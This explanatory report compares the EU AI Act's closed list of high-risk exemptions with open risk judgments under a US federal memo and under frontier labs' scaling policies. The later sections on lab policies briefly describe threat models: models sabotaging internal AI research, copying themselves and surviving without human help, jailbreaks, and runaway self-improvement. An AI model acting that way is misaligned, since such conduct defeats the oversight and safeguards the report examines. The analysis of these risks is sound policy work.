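# Closed exception lists and open risk judgment in AI safety frameworks

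## What does it mean to exempt an AI system, and in what two ways can it be done?

Exempting an AI system means deciding that it need not meet duties that would otherwise apply to it. Legislatures and AI companies attach their strictest duties, such as safety testing, documentation and human oversight, to broad classes of system, defined by what the systems are for or what they can do. These classes include some harmless systems. For example, software that books job interviews and software that rejects applicants are both used in recruitment, but only the second can keep someone from getting a job. Safety frameworks therefore nearly always allow exemptions.

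An AI system can be exempted through a closed list or an open risk judgment. A closed list sets out in advance the only conditions under which an exemption is possible. In an open risk judgment, someone grants an exemption case by case, based on an argument that the risk is low enough. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI in force since August 2024, has a closed list for many of the systems it covers. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rely on such arguments when they decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards.

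### One hiring tool under two frameworks

A program might read the CVs sent in for a vacancy, extract each applicant's education and work history, and file the results in a database that recruiters can search. The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, their providers, roughly the companies that develop them, will have to meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. EU lawmakers have already postponed this deadline once.

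The provider of the CV program can escape those requirements by showing that the program meets one of four conditions in the Act, all of which describe minor or supporting tasks. Lawyers call an exemption written into a statute a derogation, and these four are derogations. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples from the EU's executive body, has this very program among the exempt systems, on the ground that its function is limited and does not materially affect who gets hired. (The page describes the task as "narrow procedural" but cites the letter of the condition for preparatory tasks. The slip makes no difference to the provider, who needs only one condition.)

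Suppose the provider then adds a feature that scores the applicants and shows recruiters the top five. The system loses its exemption, because the European Commission classes such a tool as high-risk even where recruiters keep full discretion to override the ranking. The provider cannot keep the exemption by arguing that the ranking is accurate or that recruiters mostly ignore it. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for consultation in May, rule out any separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. A system must meet one of the conditions to be exempt, however safe it is, and one that does may be exempt even though "certain risks might remain".

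US federal agencies that want to use the same program follow different rules. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued memo M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, according to *Memo 25-21* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The memo presumes that certain uses of AI are "high-impact", including screening job applicants. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office, says that an agency must accept that label unless it determines that its use does not fit the definition, in which case it must notify its chief AI officer in writing. The definition, quoted in a law firm's *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*, covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

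The agency can easily argue for exempting the CV database, because the program only files what applicants wrote and managers read the applications themselves. An agency could also try to argue for exempting the ranking tool, perhaps by showing that two managers score every applicant before either sees the ranking, so the ranking is not a principal basis for any decision. That argument might fail, but under the AI Act the provider could not make it at all.

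Strictly speaking, the US official is arguing about a definition rather than about risk in general. But the definition depends on how much the output matters to people's rights and safety, and no list limits which facts may count, so this report treats the argument as a modest open risk judgment. Frontier labs make much longer arguments of the same kind. The fullest is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of these arguments are inability arguments, based on the claim that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm. Others are based on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose.

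### Four things that people call exemptions

People use the word "exempt" for at least four situations, and the person who must justify the result is not the same in each.

A system may fall outside a framework's scope. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that some automated decision-making software does not meet this definition. A recruiter's spreadsheet that sorts applicants by postcode is probably one example. Its maker would not need an exemption because the high-risk duties would not apply to the spreadsheet.

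A system may be within scope and still not reach a trigger, which is the fact that brings a system under a duty, such as a use, a capability or an amount of training compute (the calculation that went into making a model). For the hiring tool, the trigger is its use to select people. A program that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording and one that helps applicants tailor their own CVs are both AI systems related to hiring, but nobody uses them to select people, so the trigger is absent. The Commission's examples page lists both as "out of scope", meaning outside the scope of the listed use, not of the whole Act.

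Meeting a listed condition is a different case. The CV database is an AI system, and its use would trigger the high-risk duties if not for the derogation. Its provider has to show that the derogation applies.

The last kind of exemption is the waiver, in which an official accepts that the duties apply but lifts some of them. A second law-firm summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, reports that under M-25-21 an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a high-impact system, and that the agency must release the waiver publicly. A waiver differs from the risk determination that could exempt the hiring tool, because an agency that seeks a waiver concedes that its system is high-impact, while an agency that makes the determination denies it. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers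 and determinations as separate items that agencies must publish, each with a justification.

In practice, these situations differ in the burden of proof, which determines who must show what and who loses when the evidence is unclear. A regulator who wants to enforce a duty will usually have to show that its triggering condition is met. Once the regulator has done so, whoever seeks an exemption must show that it applies.

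This picture is less clear for frontier models. Labs commonly use a capability threshold as their trigger, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anyone can check what a hiring tool is sold for, but labs have to infer from tests whether a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the tests may mislead. A lab that reports a model as "below the threshold" is therefore making an inability argument, even if it appears only to note that a trigger is absent. Because the lab doesn't apply the stricter safeguards on the basis of that argument, this report counts such decisions as open risk judgments, whatever the lab calls them.

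### Rules, standards and what they cost

Legal theorists have studied this choice for decades as one between rules and standards. "No driving above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard. A closed list is made of rules, and an open risk judgment applies a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, put the difference down to timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act; a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards, when a case comes up. Somebody has to work out what the law should require in either event, and the question is whether to do that work once at the start or again in every case. Rules cost more to write and less to apply. If a rule costs R to write and r to apply each time, and a standard costs S to write and s to apply, then over n cases the rule is cheaper when

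n × (s − r) > R − S.

Suppose the rule takes 1,000 hours to draft and one hour to apply to each case, while the standard takes 100 hours to draft and ten to apply. The rule saves nine hours per case, so the two take the same total time at 100 cases, and the rule takes less after that. A rule suits hiring tools because many come to market and they resemble one another. The resemblance matters because the drafters' work doesn't help with a case they did not foresee.

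Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Both rules and standards can be simple or detailed. Critics who call rules too blunt often compare a simple rule with a subtle standard, when the drafters could have written a more detailed rule with more work.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) argues that the main drawback of rules is that they don't always fit their purposes. Every rule stands in for a purpose by generalising. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive, but some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some forty-year-olds are not. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule is over-inclusive when it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which its purpose doesn't require, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude bears. Better drafting helps only up to a point, because a rule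 that fits every known case may still not fit one that nobody imagined. On Schauer's account, people must follow a rule even in the cases it doesn't fit for it to count as a rule. An official who sets it aside whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose is treating it as only a rule of thumb.

If the condition for an exemption is too broad, it produces false negatives, which are dangerous systems that are exempted. For example, a CV database that fails to recognise foreign degrees, so that people who hold them never appear in a recruiter's search, might well meet the Act's condition and still do harm. A condition that is too narrow produces false positives, which are harmless systems held to the stricter duties, such as a ranking tool that nobody consults.

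Schauer argued for following rules because officials who are free to correct a rule's mistakes will also make their own. He compared a procedure that errs six times in a thousand with one that errs ten times. The first is better even if each of its six errors is obvious and looks easy to fix. He also imagined a police officer who has good reason to tap a phone without a warrant in a case that is not on the "closed list of existing exceptions". The officer might be right about the case, but Schauer asked whether a police officer should have the power to rewrite the list. He thought it reasonable for whoever designs an institution to withhold that power from people who are likely to overrate their own judgment. On this view, rules allocate power, a theme he developed in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991).

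Schauer treated pure rules and pure judgment as the ends of a scale, and real frameworks fall in between. Under the US memo, a use's place on the list is decisive unless the agency has grounds to conclude otherwise. The European guidelines call for reading the four conditions narrowly, in light of whether a system materially influences decisions, so applying the list still takes a little judgment.

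Frontier models are few, novel and potentially very harmful. On Kaplow's reasoning, the first two features favour a standard over a rule, because the work of drafting a rule would serve only a handful of cases and the next model may not resemble the last. But because the potential harm is so great, deciding what the standard requires only after a disaster would be too late. Someone therefore has to apply it to each model before release, which is expensive but bearable with so few models.

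Schauer's theory gives no such direct answer. Novelty makes any list fit worse, but it also makes the judge's errors harder to count, because nobody has a thousand past releases to count them from. The case for a list then depends on what is known about whoever would otherwise judge, such as their competence and what they stand to gain. A lab that has spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it is the sort of judge that the designer in Schauer's theory would want to bind. Of the two theories, Schauer's is the better guide here, because drafting and review costs are small beside the harm that one wrong exemption could do.

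### Who applies the test

The form of the test and who judges it are separate choices. *From Principles to Rules (2024)*, a paper on regulating frontier AI, similarly separates how specific a requirement should be from who should specify it. Writing a test is also a different job from applying it. In the EU, the legislature wrote the four conditions and the Commission may add to or modify them, but the provider decides whether its own system meets one, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

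| Who judges | Closed list | Open risk judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or user itself | AI Act: a provider checks its own system against the four conditions | M-25-21: an agency determines that its own use is not high-impact |
| An outside reviewer | An auditor confirms that a system meets a written condition | Independent experts assess a developer's safety case |
| A regulator | An authority checks the condition, then grants the exemption | An authority accepts or rejects a safety case before release |

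The top row describes real arrangements, and the other four cells are possible designs. The table gives little support for the common view that a closed list is strict and a risk argument is lax. A provider that interprets a listed condition loosely, with nobody checking, may get away with more than a developer who has to persuade a sceptical regulator.

Three kinds of failure can occur in any of the six cells. Gaming means shaping a system, its description or the evidence about it to win an exemption the system does not merit. The seller of a ranking tool might relabel it as database search with results "sorted by relevance", or a lab might run only the tests it expects its model to fail and report the failures as proof of inability. Rigidity occurs when a fixed condition gives the wrong answer and nobody involved has the power to depart from it, as with the police officer and the phone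 tap. The third failure is the false negative, which can come from gaming, from a condition that technological change has made obsolete, or from an honest mistake by a careful judge. A false positive costs a developer money and causes delay. A false negative may deny applicants a fair hearing when the system is a hiring tool, and could lead to deaths when it is a frontier model.

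## How does the EU AI Act's list of exemptions work?

The EU's closed list of exemptions is in Article 6 of the AI Act, which sets out which systems count as high-risk. A provider first checks whether its system has one of the uses that the Act treats as high-risk, then whether the system meets one of four conditions for an exemption, and finally whether it profiles people, which rules an exemption out. If the system qualifies, the provider writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. It can then start selling the system without waiting for an authority to approve the exemption.

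### Which systems need an exemption

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety check under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The four conditions apply only to systems in this second group.

Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The employment uses include recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, and monitoring of workers' performance, according to the official text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. A few entries have their own exceptions. For example, scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but detecting financial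 fraud is not. A provider of fraud-detection software therefore doesn't need to rely on any of the four conditions, because Annex III doesn't list that use as high-risk.

Whether a system has a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Providers could abuse their control over this description, and the European Commission tries to limit such abuse in its draft guidelines of May 2026. If a provider markets an assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will take the intended purpose to include them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the assistant doing it, such as sorting job applicants.

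A provider can't avoid the high-risk label just by putting a human in charge of the final decision. The European Commission reasons that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human involvement matters only as evidence that one of the four conditions applies, for example when a person finishes an assessment before the system starts work.

### The four conditions

A system can qualify for an exemption if it performs "a narrow procedural task". The Act's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates. According to the Commission, a task that involves value judgements does not qualify. Software for visa applications may scan each file, put the documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. It no longer qualifies if it labels documents as more or less useful,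 hides some of them or comments on the applicant's credibility.

A system may also be exempt if it improves the result of work a person has already finished. The Commission stresses that lawmakers wrote "improve", not "review". Software may flag contradictions in a completed decision or link its conclusions to the evidence, but it may not produce a materially different result or alter anyone's legal or economic position. This distinction is slight in practice, since a caseworker who corrects a flagged error may well change the outcome. The exemption seems to depend on the caseworker, not the software, making the change.

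The system may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns. The standard example is software that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. The Commission accepts that this condition allows software a more substantial role than the others do, because its findings can lead a person to replace an earlier assessment. It therefore requires that the earlier assessment be complete, that the software only compare it with previous decisions and not propose a new assessment, and that the human review that follows be "meaningful and comprehensive".

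Finally, the system may perform a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files, before the assessment begins. A program that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions can qualify, but one that recommends what to do in a particular case can't, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation decisive. This condition overlaps with the one for narrow procedural tasks, but a procedural task can also take place during the assessment.

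### The bar on profiling

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. AI processing is always automated, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data to evaluate anyone.

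Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve predicting or judging anything about them. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number isn't profiling either, since it evaluates goods. The bar on exempting systems that profile people can also protect people whom a system isn't meant to assess. The Commission describes software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The software might meet the condition for detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

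Many of the uses in Annex III involve evaluating people, including scoring credit, predicting reoffending and judging job candidates. Systems that do these things directly can't be exempted because they profile people, so there is no need to decide whether their tasks are "narrow" or "preparatory".

### One recruitment tool in two versions

Suppose a law firm uses software to check applicants' licences. The software looks up the bar membership number each applicant has given in the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Staff follow up any problem by hand. The provider offers a second version that also searches for employment gaps, debts and controversial posts online, and combines everything into a rating of low, medium or high risk. The Commission gives examples of both kinds of software in its guidelines, classing the first as exempt and the second as high-risk.

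| Question | Licence check | Licence check with risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task? | Yes: it confirms a single fact | No: the rating is a value judgement |
| Improves finished human work? | No: nobody has assessed the applicant yet | No: nobody has assessed the applicant yet |
| Detects patterns in past decisions? | No: it looks at current applicants | No: it looks at current applicants |
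| Preparatory task? | Probably, if it runs before the assessment | No: it evaluates the individual applicant |
| Profiles people? | No | Yes |
| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

The Commission cites only the condition for narrow procedural tasks to explain why the licence check is exempt. The other answers in that column follow from its explanations of the conditions.

The provider could recover an exemption by giving the software a different task that doesn't involve evaluating current applicants. The software could check a recruiter's finished report for contradictions, which might count as improving completed work. Or it could look for bias in anonymised records of past hiring decisions, which the Commission accepts under the condition for detecting patterns.

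The licence check can do harm, for example when the register is out of date, but it is exempt, like the CV database that overlooks foreign degrees.

### Is "no significant risk" a separate test?

Under the first sentence of Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk where it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. Under the second sentence, this applies where any of the four conditions is met. The relationship between these two sentences determines how closed the list is.

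One could read Article 6(3) as making low risk the test, with the conditions only as examples. A provider could then claim an exemption by showing in some other way that its system was safe, which would make the article an open risk judgment. Another reading is that a provider must both meet a condition and show that the risk is low. Or meeting a condition could be enough, and the opening statement could only explain why lawmakers chose these conditions.

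The rest of Article 6 supports the last of these readings. Paragraph 6 lets the Commission add conditions when there is evidence that some Annex III systems don't pose a significant risk. If low risk were enough for an exemption, those systems would already be exempt without a new condition. Paragraph 7 requires the Commission to delete a condition when this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. That suggests that a system can meet a condition and still be dangerous, whereas under a cumulative test such a system would already be high-risk. This second argument is weaker, because the Commission might also want to delete a condition that providers kept misapplying. The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines, where it calls the conditions exhaustive.

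So the list is closed. Elsewhere, for the largest general-purpose models, the Act does let providers argue that the risk is low.

Risk still has some influence on how officials read the conditions. The Commission reads them narrowly, citing the fundamental rights at stake, and this can only disadvantage the provider. An authority can refuse to apply a condition because the system affects decisions too much, but evidence that a system is harmless doesn't broaden a condition.

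The Commission's own examples don't fully separate whether a system fits an exemption from how much risk it poses. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, partly because it "poses only limited risks". If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk. For such recruitment systems, the Commission recommends examining the possible effect on people's careers and the risk of discrimination. This is hard to distinguish from a risk assessment, even if its official purpose is to help interpret "narrow procedural task". A provider with a borderline product could reasonably be unsure what to document.

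The provider has the burden of proof, so it should normally lose when the evidence is unclear, although the guidelines contain no general rule that doubtful cases are high-risk. The provider can ask the market surveillance authorities or the Commission's help desk questions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's interpretation.

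### Systems split into exempt parts

A provider might try to keep a ranking tool exempt by splitting it into modules. One could extract skills from each CV, another could count how many of those skills appear in the job advertisement, and a third could sort the applicants by that count. Each module looks like a narrow procedural task on its own.

The Commission responds by assessing the modules together. If their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, they count as one high-risk system and the separate parts lose their exemptions. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A part can keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the decision.

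This works well against a single provider that designs all three modules, but it is harder to apply when the parts come from different companies. The CV database from the previous section is exempt when recruiters search it themselves, but an employer might later connect it to another company's ranking tool. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Those duties would probably fall on the employer or whoever connected the two products, not on the maker of the database. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

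The draft is also inconsistent about agents. In one paragraph the Commission denies the exemption to linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. In another it appears to deny it to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems", whatever the purpose. The narrower version makes more sense, since under the broader one an interview scheduler would lose the exemption merely because an agent operates it. Article 6 has no explicit rule on split systems, so the Commission's approach depends on courts accepting its view of what counts as the "system".

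### How lawmakers arrived at the list

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The original proposal had no exemption of this kind, so every system with an Annex III use was high-risk. Both of the EU's legislative bodies thought this would catch too many harmless systems, but they disagreed on the remedy.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a version in December 2022 that would exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 proposed an open risk judgment, under which a system with an Annex III use would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Parliament added an outside check by requiring a provider that thought its system posed no such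 risk to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object.

EU negotiators moved towards a list of conditions in autumn 2023. More than a hundred civil society organisations had called for a return to the 2021 text, arguing that companies would have a strong incentive to classify their systems as harmless. Parliament's legal service also criticised a draft of the conditions, mainly because it left too much to developers' assessment and created legal uncertainty.

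The final deal, reached in December 2023, kept the list and self-assessment, along with the bar on exempting systems that profile people and the duties to document and register exemptions. Negotiators dropped both the open test that Parliament had wanted and the authority's chance to object before a system went on sale. The list makes it clearer what a provider has to show, but it does little about the critics' other complaint, that providers judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions.

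### What providers record and who can check it

A provider must write its assessment before it puts the system on the market. The Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, state which exemption condition applies and why, and explain why the system doesn't profile people. The expected contents don't include test results or error rates. National authorities can ask for the assessment at any time.

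An exemption also affects the customer. If the provider of a recruitment tool decides that the tool is exempt, the employer using it does not have the duties that the Act places on users of high-risk systems. The Commission encourages customers to look up the exemption in the EU database. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to both the provider and the customer.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a set of amendments to the AI Act put forward in November 2025, would have ended the registration of exempted systems in the database. Parliament and the Council rejected that change. In the amending law they adopted instead, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortened the database entry.

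The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the current list of required information, requires the provider to give contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose and market status, and the condition on which the provider relies. The earlier wording, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, would also have required providers to name the countries where the system was available and give "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption.

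Losing the summary matters more than losing the list of countries. A journalist or rival company can still compare a system's stated purpose with the condition its provider claims, and a "candidate ranking tool" registered as a narrow procedural task would stand out. But a cautiously worded purpose, such as "organises applications for recruiters", reveals little, and the reasoning that might expose the problem is now in a file that only authorities can request.

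Market surveillance authorities can investigate a system that they suspect is wrongly exempted. They can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and fine or otherwise penalize a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. The 2026 amendments move some of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. With some exceptions, the office is now solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those that form part of a very large online platform. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending articles, which include the office's powers to inspect premises and demand access to systems.

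All these checks come after the provider has made its decision. A wrongly exempted hiring tool could therefore screen thousands of applicants before an authority reviewed its file, and the authority would first need a reason to single out that entry.

### How the list can change

The Commission can change the four conditions through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. Either Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

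Article 6 makes it easier to tighten the list than to loosen it. The Commission may add or modify a condition when it has "concrete and reliable evidence" of harmless systems being treated as high-risk. It must delete a condition when it has evidence of the same quality that the deletion is necessary to maintain protection. No change to the conditions may reduce the overall level of protection. The July 2026 version of Article 6 keeps the four original conditions, with the same wording as the European Commission's *Article 6*, a copy from before the amendments.

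The Commission can also add uses to Annex III or remove them. It must weigh many factors, including how autonomously the systems act, how much people depend on the results and whether mistakes can be reversed. This is close to an open judgment of risk, but it differs from the one Parliament proposed in 2023 because the Commission makes it for a whole class of systems. A provider with a single product must apply the list as it stands.

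### The delay until December 2027

Nobody knows yet how providers will use the list, because the duties for systems with an Annex III use have been delayed from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for high-risk products and safety components have been delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that enforce the rules were not ready on time. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

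The guidelines are also late. Article 6 required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, on 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December 2026, so the rule on split systems and the narrow reading of the conditions could still change.

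The postponement also gives companies more time to qualify for a much simpler exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect have to meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers clarified in 2026 that this exemption covers every unit of a given type and model if at least one was lawfully on the market before the deadline. A company that starts selling a ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements or any of the four conditions, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030.

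## What must a frontier lab show before a model escapes stronger safeguards?

Frontier labs write their own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In a threshold policy, a lab names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It sets out how it will assess whether a model has that capability and which safeguards will apply if it does. Unlike the AI Act, these policies have no list of harmless tasks. A model escapes the stronger safeguards when the lab finds that the model is below the capability threshold or that the policy doesn't call for assessing it.

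Refusing dangerous requests doesn't exempt a model from stronger safeguards. Suppose a model could explain how to rescue a failed virus culture but refuses to. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined user might get past the refusals. If that version gives real help, the model is above the threshold, and OpenAI has to show that the refusals work as a safeguard.

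Labs adopted these policies voluntarily, although *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have since built on them. Labs can also rewrite their own policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### Anthropic's fixed tests and what replaced them

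The first version of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

To show that a model had not reached that level, Anthropic used evaluations specified in advance. The policy also set numbers for running them, some of which appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic was to spend 1% of compute on elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do) and keep a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). It had to repeat the tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of other improvements.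 If the buffer really was sixfold, the company would test again before using it up.

This was the closest that Anthropic came to a closed list. Its advantage was that anyone inside the company could tell when Anthropic broke its own rules. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) preserves an October 2024 review that found several such lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and those in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe.

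In the October 2024 version, Anthropic replaced the specified tests with an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This case is an inability argument, and it made the exemption an open risk judgment. Anthropic could now choose its tests, but a good score on them was no longer enough. The company had to try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as it expected a real adversary would, and informally estimate how further training would change the results. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

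One fixed condition remained in a looser form: Anthropic had to make a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run. For example, a model trained with twice as much compute as its predecessor, using algorithms that were 1.5 times as efficient, would have three times the effective compute. If it also had only four months' worth of later improvements, it would not need a new assessment. The condition was easy to check, but it exempted models improved with little added compute and time, whether or not the improvements had made them more dangerous.

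Anthropic also changed what happens when a model reaches one threshold. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed stricter safeguards. From 2024, the same ability led only to further evaluation and faster preparation. A lab can therefore exempt a model from stricter safeguards by deciding that a capability no longer requires them, even if it hasn't found that the model lacks the capability.

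The May 2025 revision contained a different kind of exemption: Anthropic still had to protect the same models, but not against certain employees. Its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard already did not cover theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

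Anthropic justified this by the kinds of harm the standard was meant to prevent. For biological weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into dropping its restrictions) than from theft. For automated AI research, it worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft. The argument is reasonable if those are the harms that matter, but an employee who sold the weights to a hostile government would cause a harm that neither scenario covers.

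Anthropic retained its central promise through these changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

### A "strong argument" and a Risk Report

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It has four thresholds:

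- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy that the AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer "make a strong argument" about the resulting risk. At the first threshold, for example, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic suggests measures that such an argument would probably need, including restrictions that are hard to jailbreak, but the policy requires no particular test or level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges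 that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

A developer can still use an inability argument for a model that is over a threshold. A system reaches the sabotage threshold as soon as sabotage is plausible, and Anthropic accepts that the first arguments for the system's safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". The developer of a model over the threshold must therefore make its case in more detail, but it doesn't always have to add safeguards.

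Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations for the industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it lists its own plans in a separate column. For the first threshold, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones. For automated research, it promises certain security projects, monitoring and reports, but does not guarantee how safe the result will be. A company gains less from a model falling below a threshold if it has promised less for models above it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

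Anthropic must publish its reasoning whatever its competitors do. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. The report must cover the evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

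A newly released model needs its own risk analysis between reports only if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. This test replaces the earlier fourfold compute limit and has no numerical threshold. The next Risk Report must still cover an exempt model, but the model could be in public use for about seven months by then, because a report may leave out models released in the 30 days before its publication and the next report may come six months later. Anthropic does publish system cards with new releases, describing each model and its test results.

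The policy's most exact threshold is for AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

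In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that only the overall rate of progress counts. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools restored it to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains. The threshold would still not be met on this ground, because the overall rate would be the same as before. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That aim is defensible, but the rule means a lab could depend on AI for half of its progress and still be below this part of the threshold.

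### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the current version in April 2025. Under the current version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
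| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

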